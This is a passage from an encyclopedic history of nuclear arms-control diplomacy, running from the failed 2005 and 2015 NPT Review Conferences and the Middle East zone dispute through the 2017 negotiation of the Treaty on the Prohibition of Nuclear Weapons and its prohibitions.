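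At the preparatory meetings of 2002 and 2003, American officials said that they no longer supported all thirteen steps but remained committed to Article VI. In 2004 John Bolton, the State Department's under-secretary for arms control, warned against diverting attention from violations to "Article VI issues that do not exist". According to Kurosawa, the United States now treated the outcomes of the 1995 and 2000 conferences as no longer effective because the security environment had changed so much. Delegates to the 2004 meeting failed to agree on an agenda.

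### The dispute over the agenda

Delegates from 153 of the 188 parties met in New York from 2 to 27 May 2005. The president, Sérgio de Queiroz Duarte of Brazil, had travelled widely to find an acceptable agenda, but the conference opened without one. The dispute was over the item on reviewing the treaty's operation. Under this item, delegates to the 2000 conference were to take into account the decisions and resolution of 1995. Most states expected the 2005 version to mention the final document of 2000 as well, but the United States refused to accept this.

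The Indonesian chair of the 2004 preparatory meeting had suggested that the agenda list the dates of all the conferences with an agreed outcome (1975, 1985, 1995 and 2000). The United States rejected this at the time but accepted it shortly before the 2005 conference. Egypt then turned it down because it wanted the agenda to single out 1995 and 2000.

On 6 May Duarte put forward an agenda that mentioned no earlier conference. An attached statement promised a review "in the light of the decisions and the resolution of previous Conferences". That phrase covered the 1995 conference, which had produced decisions and a resolution, but did not clearly cover the final document of the 2000 conference. According to the Arms Control Association, Egypt asked to replace "in the light of" with "taking into account" and to add the word "outcomes". Johnson considers this a modest amendment and faults Duarte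 for not putting it to the meeting, where the United States would have had to object in public. Duarte suspended the session and went back to private talks.

Egypt withdrew its amendment on 11 May, and the conference adopted Duarte's version. In return, Malaysia read a statement for the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) that explicitly cited the 2000 decision to adopt the final document by consensus. An asterisk in the agenda pointed to the attached statements, and the movement believed this put its interpretation on the record beside the president's.

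### Five days of substance

The three Main Committees still could not begin, because the parties disagreed about which subsidiary bodies to create. The NAM wanted one for disarmament and another for security assurances, on which the 2000 conference had asked for recommendations. Duarte persuaded the NAM to accept a single body for both. The United States then objected to any mention of assurances in that body's title or mandate, which frustrated its allies. UNIDIR's *2005 NPT RevCon fails to agree on a consensus document* also reports a disagreement over whether the body on regional issues should deal only with the 1995 Middle East resolution. Delegates settled these disputes on 18 May. The committees had been due to start on 5 May and now had little more than five working days.

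Only the disarmament committee sent a report to the conference president. He took it no further because it contained so many brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. The United States had marked for deletion almost all of the section on practical steps and had rejected a draft on security assurances.

In the safeguards committee, Iran insisted on removing a paragraph that called on it to ratify its Additional Protocol and keep enrichment suspended, arguing that it was cooperating with inspectors and should not be singled out. The United States and some Western states opposed another paragraph, which proposed denying Israel nuclear cooperation until it joined the NPT. Iran and Egypt blocked the report on regional issues, so the committee submitted nothing.

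The committee on nuclear energy came closest to agreement. One of its subsidiary bodies had drafted text on withdrawal from the treaty, prompted by North Korea, but Egypt would not let the committee attach it to its report. According to Johnson, Egypt reportedly objected on procedural grounds after the committee had ignored its paper on universal membership. Fox News' *Nuclear Treaty Conference Offers Nothing New* attributes the refusal to Egypt's wish to keep the option of leaving the treaty as long as Israel had nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since universal membership in the Middle East would require Israel to join. When the chair dropped the withdrawal text, the United States blocked the rest of the report.

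The five nuclear-weapon states also failed to agree on a joint statement, though they had agreed on one in 2000. Arms Control Today quotes a European official who said that the United States had refused a Russian demand to promote the test ban.

Delegates even argued about the final report, which did little more than list participants, officials and meetings. The British ambassador, John Freeman, insisted that the asterisk in the agenda referred only to the president's statement. Several Western delegations privately disagreed with him, but on the last day the secretariat removed the text of the Malaysian statement. Egypt and the NAM had given way on the agenda partly in exchange for that text.

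### Explanations of the failure

In PBS's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference Ends Without an Agreement*, a Reuters correspondent said that American officials privately blamed Iran and Egypt, while developing countries blamed the United States for trying to back out of its promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) blamed all three countries and described the United States and Iran as being in "an unholy alliance" because each stopped the discussion it feared.

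The main argument against Egypt is that it caused delay. Its amendment held up the agenda for five of the fourteen days before the committees could start. It had also rejected the list of dates that the United States was by then willing to accept, which would probably have allowed an earlier start. But Egypt was defending an outcome that nearly every other state wanted to keep, and it would not have needed to if the United States had not challenged that outcome. A dispute between Washington and the NAM over security assurances took up most of the week after 11 May.

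Duarte later put more weight on the Middle East, calling it a "perennial disagreement" that contributed especially to the failures of both 2005 and 2015 (Duarte 2015). This helps explain Egypt's conduct and the collapse of the regional report, but not why the disarmament committee failed or why the five could not agree among themselves about the test ban.

Johnson also blames poor leadership. Unlike his predecessor in 1995, Duarte did not seek separate decisions on particular issues, and the European Union and the NAM arrived with long position papers but no strategy. The New Agenda Coalition had nearly collapsed, with Egypt and Sweden barely speaking to each other. Better management might have saved an agreement on a narrow subject, but it could hardly have produced a full final document, because the United States would not endorse the test ban and Iran would not accept any text that implied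 it had broken the rules.

Kurosawa notes that the disputes in 2005 covered more subjects than before. In 1990 and 1995 the committees on safeguards and nuclear energy had agreed on their reports, and only the disarmament committee had failed. In 2005 all three faced serious new disputes. A more cooperative United States would therefore have removed only some of the obstacles, though probably the largest. In 2010, when the American administration again accepted the earlier outcomes, the parties agreed on a final document despite the continuing dispute over Iran's programme. They did so partly by not criticising Iran by name.

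### What non-nuclear-weapon states concluded

Before the conference ended, leading NAM states made it known that they preferred no agreement to a weak one. A new consensus text that left out the thirteen steps would have let the United States claim that the parties had replaced them. Without a new text, the commitments of 1995 and 2000 remained the latest agreed standard. Johnson accepts this reasoning as far as the treaty is concerned. But she thinks the majority's unwillingness to stand up to a few states sent would-be proliferators and nuclear-armed states the dangerous message that the non-proliferation regime was too weak to stop them.

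Some governments did not regard the conference as a failure. Duarte (2005), in *A President's Assessment of the 2005 NPT Review Conference*, suggests that they were content because nobody had imposed new constraints on them. According to the United Nations, he told reporters that it was "hasty and superficial" to call the conference a failure.

The experience nevertheless lowered the value of promises made by consensus. The United States had joined the consensus in 2000 and treated the result as obsolete four years later, without breaking the treaty. The other parties could complain but could not make it keep its promises. They had made the NPT permanent in 1995 in return for promises of the same kind. Reaching Critical Will (2005), a disarmament campaign group, wrote that the "permanence with accountability" promised then "now seems hollow". Johnson reports that some states had begun to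 repeat their old criticisms of the permanent extension.

They wanted different remedies. The NAM continued to demand security assurances in a binding treaty, which a later government could not disregard so easily. Canada wanted the parties to meet every year and to have a standing bureau that could call emergency sessions, for example if another state announced its withdrawal. Ireland, Sweden and South Korea also favoured stronger powers for the parties. South Korea's main grievance was with North Korea, and its delegate spoke of the NPT's "miserable failure" to contain that threat. The conference adopted none of these proposals.

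## The humanitarian campaign and the failed 2015 Review Conference, 2010–2015

On the first day of their May 2010 review conference in New York, the NPT's members settled the agenda dispute that had consumed much of the 2005 conference. They adopted an agenda that referred to both the 1995 decisions and the 2000 final document. American policy had changed under Barack Obama, who took office in 2009 and wanted to halt the treaty's decline, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). On 28 May the parties agreed on a final document, the first substantive one from a review conference in a decade, according to Meyer (2011) in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*.

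A sentence in the 2010 Review Conference's final document about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons gave a group of governments the basis for a campaign to ban them. The document also promised a 2012 conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and that promise led to the breakdown of the 2015 Review Conference.

### The 2010 final document

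The president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, wrote the review of the previous five years on his own responsibility. The parties took note of it but adopted only the conclusions, which contain 64 actions and a plan for the Middle East. Twenty-two of the actions deal with disarmament, 24 with non-proliferation and 18 with peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

In the final document, the five nuclear-weapon states repeated their "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the parties confirmed that the practical steps of 2000 were still valid. Action 5 commits the five to "accelerate concrete progress" on disarmament, but it sets no date for any reduction. It only calls on them to "promptly engage" on matters such as smaller stockpiles, a lesser role for nuclear weapons in military doctrine and the risk of accidental use. The five had to report on these efforts in 2014, and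 the 2015 conference would then consider what to do next.

Under other actions, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was to discuss nuclear disarmament and security assurances, and to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. The Conference works by consensus and had not negotiated a treaty since the 1996 test ban. Kanazaki (2010) reported in *Inhumanity of nuclear weapons is stated clearly in the Final Document*, a dispatch to Hiroshima readers, that the disarmament language grew weaker with each draft.

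The humanitarian sentence appears among the principles that introduce the disarmament actions. The parties express "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirm that all states must always comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. The sentence created no new obligation, but all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted it, and "any use" includes use by them. It addresses the effects of nuclear weapons regardless of who owns them, whereas most NPT disputes are about which states may have them.

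The parties also agreed that "all States", not just those with nuclear weapons, needed to help build "the necessary framework" for a world without such weapons. They noted the UN Secretary-General's proposal to consider negotiating a nuclear weapons convention. States without nuclear weapons could later cite this passage as grounds for acting themselves.

Campaigners saw the opportunity at once. Acheson's *Thinking beyond the NPT review process* (2010) appeared in a newsletter issue that called the humanitarian language an advance towards banning the use of nuclear weapons. Rebecca Johnson, who had written the Acronym Institute's account of the 2005 conference, was by then vice-chair of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). In IPS's *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010), she argued that it was not enough to reaffirm promises made ten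 or fifteen years earlier that the nuclear-weapon states had not kept.

### From a sentence to a campaign

In April 2010, two weeks before the review conference, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, had told diplomats in Geneva that he found it hard to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with humanitarian law. He recalled Marcel Junod, a Red Cross doctor who had reached Hiroshima in September 1945 and described what he found there. Switzerland then pressed for humanitarian language at the conference. In November 2011 the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement asked governments to negotiate a binding agreement to prohibit the use of nuclear weapons and eliminate them.

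The Red Cross brought the campaign an authority that disarmament groups lacked. It takes no side in conflicts, and governments entrust it with duties under the Geneva Conventions. Its staff would also have to help the survivors of a nuclear attack, so it was assessing its own capacity when it said that it could not help them adequately.

ICAN, which doctors and other campaigners had founded in Australia in 2007, grew into a coalition of hundreds of organisations and supplied the public pressure. Many abolition groups had long wanted a convention under which the nuclear-armed states would dismantle their weapons on a verified timetable. ICAN increasingly argued for a simpler treaty that other states could conclude first. It reasoned that the nuclear-armed states could hold up a convention forever by staying away, but could not stop others from adopting a prohibition.

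In May 2012, at a preparatory meeting for the 2015 conference, Switzerland read out the first joint statement on humanitarian consequences on behalf of sixteen governments. The group included non-aligned states such as Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa, two NATO members (Norway and Denmark), and Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. Later versions had 80 supporters in April 2013, 125 that October and 155 in October 2014. Their central claim was that nuclear weapons must never be used again "under any circumstances". Japan stayed out in April 2013 because those words were hard to reconcile with its reliance on American nuclear weapons, but it joined in October, so a government could sign without wanting a ban.

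### The example of landmines and cluster munitions

The organisers took their method from two earlier treaties, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Governments had first discussed both weapons in a UN forum that worked by consensus. In 1996 the forum agreed only to restrict landmines, and in 2006 it could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. Each time, a few middle-sized states then held talks outside the forum, open to any government that wanted a ban, and completed a treaty within about two years. Canada led the talks on landmines, and Norway led those on cluster munitions.

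Each campaign shifted the debate from whether a weapon was militarily useful to what it did to people. Surgeons, survivors and aid workers gave evidence alongside diplomats. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but supporters expected the stigma to affect them anyway.

The comparison with landmines has limits. Many governments that banned landmines had stocks of them and destroyed millions of mines, while the states pressing for a nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to destroy. Armies could also replace mines with other weapons, but nuclear-armed states do not believe anything else would deter a nuclear attack. Even the stigma against landmines has weakened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

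### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. They held these meetings outside the NPT and the UN, so no state could block the agenda, and they issued summaries on their own authority instead of negotiating a text.

| Conference | States attending | Nuclear-armed states present | Main subject and finding |
|---|---|---|---|
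| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | India, Pakistan | Immediate effects; no state or international body could adequately help the victims of a detonation |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | India, Pakistan | Longer-term effects on climate, food and economies; the harm would cross borders |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | India, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | Effects of testing, risk of accidental use, and law; no comprehensive legal ban existed |

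The five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away from Oslo, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical steps in existing forums. Their absence probably helped the organisers, who could set the direction without them. In his summary of the Nayarit meeting, the Mexican chair went beyond the evidence and called for a legally binding instrument. He noted that earlier weapons had been outlawed before states eliminated them, and described the meeting as "a point of no return". Several umbrella states objected that they had come to discuss facts.

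Little of the evidence was new to specialists. Scientists had studied fallout and the cooling effect of smoke from burning cities since the Cold War, though newer models suggested that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage harvests worldwide. The research on accidents was more awkward for the nuclear-armed states because it documented false alarms and misjudgements that had brought them close to using the weapons. At the conferences, officials from small states who had never taken part in nuclear diplomacy learned that a distant war could cause hunger in their own countries.

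Nuclear-armed states and their allies agree that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, so the findings about consequences do not settle whether states should give up nuclear deterrence. These states say that fear of such a war prevents one. Supporters of a ban reply that deterrence has to work every time, and that no one can repair the damage if it fails. The evidence on accidents best supports their case, since deterrence does not prevent a war that nobody chose. But a ban that the nuclear-armed states refuse to join would not remove the danger of accidental war.

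### The Austrian pledge

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria read out its summary as chair and then a separate pledge in its own name. It called on NPT members to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and promised to work with governments, the Red Cross, parliamentarians and campaigners to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" the weapons. Because the pledge was a national statement, Austria could make it without anyone's consent and then invite others to endorse it.

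The supposed gap was that no treaty banned nuclear weapons for everyone, although treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. Opponents of the pledge denied that there was a gap. They held that Article VI already provided for disarmament, and that the nuclear-weapon states lacked the security they needed to carry it out.

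The wording left open how to fill the gap, so governments that wanted a ban, a full convention with inspections, or a series of smaller treaties could all endorse the same text. The pledge also presented any new law as a way to implement the NPT, which answered the charge that supporters were abandoning that treaty. Norway, which had started the conferences, did not endorse the pledge. Its government had changed in October 2013, and the new one gave more weight to NATO's position.

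### The Middle East conference that never met

Under the 2010 final document, the UN Secretary-General and the three sponsors of the 1995 Middle East resolution (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) were to convene a conference on the zone in 2012, attended by all states of the Middle East. A facilitator would consult these states, and a host government would provide the venue. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits this plan with making agreement possible in 2010.

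The plan was weak because it depended on Israel, which had not agreed to it. Israel was not a member of the NPT, so it had no say in the final document, which again stressed the importance of Israel joining the treaty. The plan also required "arrangements freely arrived at by the States of the region", so Israel could prevent a meeting of all those states by declining to attend.

The organisers did not appoint the facilitator, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava, until October 2011, when they also chose Finland as host. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and disagreement over the terms. In April 2013 Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in protest. Laajava then brought Israeli and Arab officials together for informal talks in Switzerland. Israel wanted the agenda to cover regional security in general,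 including conventional threats, while the Arab states wanted to limit it to weapons of mass destruction. The talks stopped in 2014 without an agreement.

Even a forum on what the Middle East could learn from existing nuclear-weapon-free zones had been difficult to arrange. The IAEA's members asked for one in 2000, but differences within the region delayed it until November 2011, according to the agency's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

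### The 2015 conference

Taous Feroukhi of Algeria presided over the 2015 review conference, which ran from 27 April to 22 May. Disarmament dominated the debates. Austria read a humanitarian statement on behalf of 159 states, while the nuclear-weapon states resisted any new deadline and references to a legal gap. The talks on the Middle East took place largely in private, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* reports that the final American objection therefore surprised some delegations.

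In the first week, Egypt had proposed that the Secretary-General convene the zone conference with or without Israel, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *2015 NPT Review Conference ends without an outcome document*. This would have ended Israel's ability to prevent a meeting and removed the United States and the United Kingdom as joint organisers.

Russia drafted a compromise near the end, and Feroukhi included a version of it in the draft final document she presented on the last day. Arms Control Today's *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting* describes its main elements as a deadline for the conference, a special representative to prepare it, and consultations on an agenda. The Secretary-General would have had to hold the conference by 1 March 2016.

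Late that day the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada refused to accept the plan. American officials had been ready to approve everything else in the draft, as Arms Control Today's *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* records. Their three explanations differed in emphasis:

- Rose Gottemoeller, the American under-secretary for arms control, objected to an "arbitrary deadline" and wanted a conference based on "consensus and equality". Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015) adds that she thought the timetable unrealistic.
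- The United Kingdom regretted the outcome and repeated its support for the 1995 resolution. The head of its delegation said that "this issue and this issue alone was the stumbling block", in the words quoted by United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*.
- Canada also rejected the deadline and insisted that Israel be present, according to SIPRI (2016), the Stockholm peace research institute.

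The United States blamed the Arab states for an unworkable proposal and declared that the 2010 mandate had expired. The Arab Group replied that it had been willing to accept the draft despite its flaws, according to SIPRI's account of the closing session. Egypt's representative, Hisham Badr, said his government was "extremely disappointed".

A commentary published by SIPRI disputes the three governments' case, because the draft required all the region's states to agree on the agenda by consensus, so Israel could still have influenced what the conference discussed. Israel would have lost the ability to postpone the conference indefinitely, as it and the Arab states had been doing for the previous three years. The United States worried that, once the date was fixed, the meeting might go ahead on terms Israel had not accepted. A consensus rule does conflict with a firm deadline, and delegates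 had little time to reconcile the two.

Egypt bears some responsibility for the failure because it made agreement depend on a concession that Washington was unlikely to make. European Leadership Network's *Gangs of New York* says that Egypt "overshot the runway" with its demands. But by the last day the Arab states had settled for a compromise, and the three governments that refused it had no counter-offer that the conference could adopt. Two of the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution thus rejected a plan that the third had drafted to carry it out. The refusal also protected the interests of Israel, which attended only as an observer. Arab governments saw this as the double standard they had complained of since 1995, because a state outside the treaty had more influence over the outcome than most of the treaty's members.

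### The Middle East zone since 2015

Arab states then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a one-week conference every year until the conference completes a binding treaty on the zone. The United States and Israel voted against the request. The first session took place in November 2019, and the conference has met every year since except 2020. Its 24 members are the Arab League's members, Iran and Israel.

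Israel has never attended the conference on a Middle East zone. At the sixth session, in November 2025, 22 members took part, with China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as observers. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025) calls Israel's absence "a key challenge" and regrets that the United States is the only invited observer that has never come. Members decide by consensus, so Israel could join and block a text it disliked, but it has evidently judged that joining even on those terms would give the process too much legitimacy.

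The members have worked through the contents of a future treaty one subject at a time. In 2025 they discussed how to settle disputes and what assurances to seek. They want the five nuclear-weapon states to promise, in a protocol without reservations, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone. No existing zone has obtained such a promise without reservations from all five. Some members also want to involve nuclear-armed states outside both the region and the NPT.

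The conference's members could in theory follow Tlatelolco's example and start with whichever states are ready. But the Arab states and Iran have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so a zone without Israel would leave the region's only nuclear arsenal untouched. It could still add regional inspections and bring chemical and biological weapons under the same treaty. The members insist that their conference does not replace the 1995 resolution, because they don't want to release the resolution's sponsors from their promise.

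Oman presided over the seventh session, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Oman's Foreign Ministry, *Oman chairs meeting for Conference on a Middle East Weapons of Mass*, 2026). By then the participating states were openly divided. Kuwait's ambassador criticised both the secrecy of Israel's arsenal and Iran's poor cooperation with inspectors, and he condemned Iranian attacks on Kuwait, other Gulf states and Jordan (Kuwait News, *دولة الكويت*). Iran blamed Israel and Western double standards. Its envoy also denounced neighbours that had provided bases for the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, according to the Iranian agency ABNA's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*. Israel's absence is therefore no longer the only obstacle, because several Gulf governments now want assurances about Iran's programme as well.

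### Whether the 2015 failure helped the ban's supporters

The campaign for a ban began before the 2015 review conference failed. Some 107 states had endorsed the Austrian pledge by the time the conference closed, many of them during its four weeks. They did so before anyone knew the United States would block the final document.

The conference failed over the Middle East plan rather than disarmament, and on the American account that plan was the only obstacle to agreement. The European Leadership Network is less sure, since many non-nuclear-weapon states thought the disarmament text was weak and some might have blocked it themselves. South Africa's delegate compared the proceedings to minority rule under apartheid. The American refusal spared the dissatisfied states from having to choose between accepting a weak text and being blamed for rejecting it.

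The failure helped the ban's supporters in two ways. They could now say that the NPT's consensus procedure had produced nothing on disarmament even when most members were willing to compromise. They also gained a freer hand in the General Assembly. The draft final document had recommended that the Assembly set up a consensus-based working group on legal measures for disarmament, which would have given the nuclear-weapon states a veto there too. Because the draft was not adopted, supporters were free to propose a group under the Assembly's ordinary voting rules. The Assembly created it in December 2015, and it prepared the way for the treaty negotiations of 2017.

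## Negotiating the nuclear ban treaty and what it requires, 2016–2017

The ban treaty, formally the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), forbids its members to possess, use or host nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. At the United Nations in New York, 122 states voted to adopt it on 7 July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty's supporters had moved the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so they could finish it without the nuclear-armed states.

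### From consensus to voting

The NPT's review conferences and the Conference on Disarmament both make decisions by consensus, and by 2016 they had achieved little. *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), the report of a United Nations working group that prepared the ban negotiations, notes that the UN Disarmament Commission, a separate body, had produced no substantive outcome since 1999.

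A majority in the General Assembly cannot impose a treaty on anyone. But it can convene a conference, invite every state and set the rules of procedure, and the resulting treaty binds the states that ratify it. Opponents can vote against the text or stay away, but they can't prevent the others from completing it. The ban's supporters won five votes in under a year:

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
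|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2016 | Working group strengthens its recommendation of a ban conference | 62 | 27 | 8 |
| 19 August 2016 | Working group adopts its report | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| 27 October 2016 | The Assembly's First Committee approves a draft resolution convening the conference | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | General Assembly adopts the resolution | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

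The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had escaped the consensus rule by leaving UN forums. The supporters of a nuclear ban stayed inside the UN but chose a body without a veto. This removed a reason for the nuclear-weapon states to compromise. At NPT review conferences, they sometimes accept a commitment, even a vague one, to secure an agreement, but other states could complete the ban treaty without them.

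### The working group of 2016

The Assembly voted on 7 December 2015 to set up the working group. According to UNIDIR's *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016), the group met in Geneva for fifteen days between February and August 2016, chaired by Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Most of the opposition to a ban came from 24 states, nearly all of them American allies, which proposed a "progressive approach". They wanted to bring the test-ban treaty into force, end production of material for weapons and encourage further American and Russian cuts. Under their proposal, states would negotiate a final legal framework only when arsenals had become very small.

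The other participants disagreed about what to negotiate. Many wanted the comprehensive convention that abolition groups had long sought, although it would be hard to write rules for dismantling warheads without the governments that owned them. Some preferred a framework agreement with later protocols, perhaps beginning with a ban on use. A simple prohibition would require less, and its supporters considered it the most viable option for immediate action because negotiations could begin and the treaty could take effect without universal support. The African, Southeast Asian, and Latin American and Caribbean groups, with 97 members in total, backed holding talks in 2017.

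By August the delegations had negotiated a text that most of them thought was agreed. The ban's supporters had given up the word "majority", and the draft said only that the group "recognized" a recommendation that had received "widespread support". On the last day Australia refused to accept even this and called for a vote. *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* (Reif, 2016) quotes a spokesman for Australia's foreign ministry, who described the vote as "the most effective way to register our opposition". The supporters then had no reason to keep the softer wording, so they amended the text to say that the group itself "recommended" the conference, and they won both votes.

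The UN did not record how each state voted. Nielsen (2016), in *2016 Open Ended Working Group*, reports that 19 of the 24 progressive states voted against the report, while Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal abstained. She suspects the abstainers, especially Japan and the Netherlands, were under pressure at home. A commentary from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute (2016) said Australia had split its supporters in half and gained "precisely nothing". Nielsen's figures suggest a smaller split, but Australia did end up with a stronger recommendation than the one it had rejected. Acheson (2016), in *OEWG recommends the General Assembly ban nuclear weapons in 2017*, counts at least 107 states behind the stronger recommendation, which is more than voted for the report, because some supporters were absent.

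### The resolution convening the conference

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa sponsored the resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to DW's *UN committee vote seeks to abolish nukes* (2016). According to the text reprinted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016), the resolution convened a conference under the Assembly's own rules of procedure "unless otherwise agreed by the conference", so consensus would apply only if the conference chose it.

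The United States told the committee that there was no "legal gap" to fill, and that technical and security problems stood in the way of disarmament. France objected that the resolution broke with the consensus approach and would undermine the NPT. Austria replied that every state could take part and that the new treaty would help carry out Article VI. The United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly* summarises these speeches. The American argument is correct about the five nuclear-weapon states, which can disarm without a new law, but that is no reason for other states not to adopt stricter rules for themselves.

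In December, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution in the full Assembly. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea did not vote. Fewer states voted in favour than in October, mainly because 32 did not vote. The United Nations roll-call lists three NATO members, Albania, Estonia and Italy, as voting in favour. All three had opposed the working group's report and none joined the negotiations, so these votes may have been mistakes.

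### Why negotiate without the nuclear-armed states

Supporters of a ban did not expect it to make any state dismantle warheads soon. The United Nations report describes a ban as "an interim or partial step", with the destruction of weapons left to future talks. Many participants wanted governments to stop discussing how to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and instead stigmatise them by changing attitudes towards policies that treat them as acceptable. Malaysia later said the treaty stigmatised the weapons rather than the states that had them.

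The treaty's supporters wanted a legal ban to strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons. Liechtenstein's delegate said in 2017 that nuclear weapons now faced a prohibition comparable to those on biological and chemical weapons. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, told the conference that nuclear weapons had always been immoral and were now also illegal. The treaty makes them illegal only for states that join it, but campaigners could use Thurlow's argument in parliaments, banks and newspapers anywhere.

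The supporters' most immediate targets were the umbrella states, which rely on American nuclear weapons. Democratic governments among them would have to explain to their voters why they could not join a ban that most other countries supported. If enough allies then refused to host nuclear weapons or take part in planning for their use, the United States would have to change its arrangements. Nielsen agreed that a ban would make things harder for these governments, but she called its effect on the nuclear-armed states an open question, since only an "enclave" of like-minded states would have negotiated it. The strategy also depends on elections, a free press and allies with something to withhold, so it puts far less pressure on Russia, China or North Korea than on NATO members.

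### The 2017 conference

The conference met in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presiding. The nuclear-armed states and many of their allies boycotted it, according to UN News Centre's *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017). Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* reports that the Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. South Africa's delegate said her country had faced "incredible" pressure to stay away. Palestine, an observer at the UN, received the right to vote.

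Whyte Gómez circulated a draft on 27 June, only ten days before the end. A comparison of the United Nations' *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) with the final text shows how much the delegations changed in that time:

| Subject | Draft of 27 June | Treaty of 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Bans use only | Bans use and threats |
| Testing | Bans nuclear explosions | Bans "test" along with "develop" and "produce" |
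| Weapons of another state | Parties must prevent stationing | The same, and any weapons already present must leave by a deadline |
| Safeguards | Keep existing obligations | Keep existing obligations and conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement |
| Victims | Help from states "in a position to do so" | Every party must help victims under its jurisdiction |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice |

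On the last day, the Netherlands asked for a recorded vote, which meant the treaty needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it, and Singapore abstained. The Dutch delegate said that Article 1 conflicted with her country's NATO commitments, that the text was not verifiable, and that the treaty's review meetings would compete with those of the NPT. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* reports these reasons and other delegations' closing statements.

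### What Article 1 prohibits

Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), each party promises that it will never "under any circumstances":

- develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices
- transfer them or control over them to anyone, or receive them
- use them or threaten to use them
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do something the treaty prohibits, or seek such help
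- allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on its territory

A government in Latin America or Africa that joins the treaty accepts few new restrictions, because the NPT and its regional nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty already impose most of them. A state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection would have to change much more. If a party asked an ally to be ready to use nuclear weapons on its behalf, it would probably be encouraging a prohibited act. The working group had listed specific bans on taking part in nuclear planning, choosing targets and training staff to handle another country's weapons. The negotiators left these out, so these activities are prohibited only if the general ban on assistance covers them, and governments can disagree about whether it does.

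#### Threats, transit and testing

The final text adds a ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons, which brings the everyday policy of nuclear-armed alliances within the treaty's terms. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat, even if nobody states it openly, whereas a ban on use alone would apply only after deterrence had failed. There was a reasonable case for leaving the addition out, because the preamble of the June draft already recalled that the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and a separate ban on nuclear threats might have suggested that the Charter did not cover them.

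Argentina, Ecuador and Iran regretted that the treaty does not mention the transit of nuclear weapons. The working group's list had included bans on nuclear-armed ships in ports and territorial waters and on nuclear-armed aircraft in national airspace. Peru said it understood the ban on assistance to cover transit, but other parties can treat the omission as permission. An explicit ban would have been hard to enforce because some navies do not disclose whether their ships carry nuclear weapons, as the dispute over Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone showed. Ecuador also wanted the treaty to ban financing nuclear weapons and making military preparations to use them.

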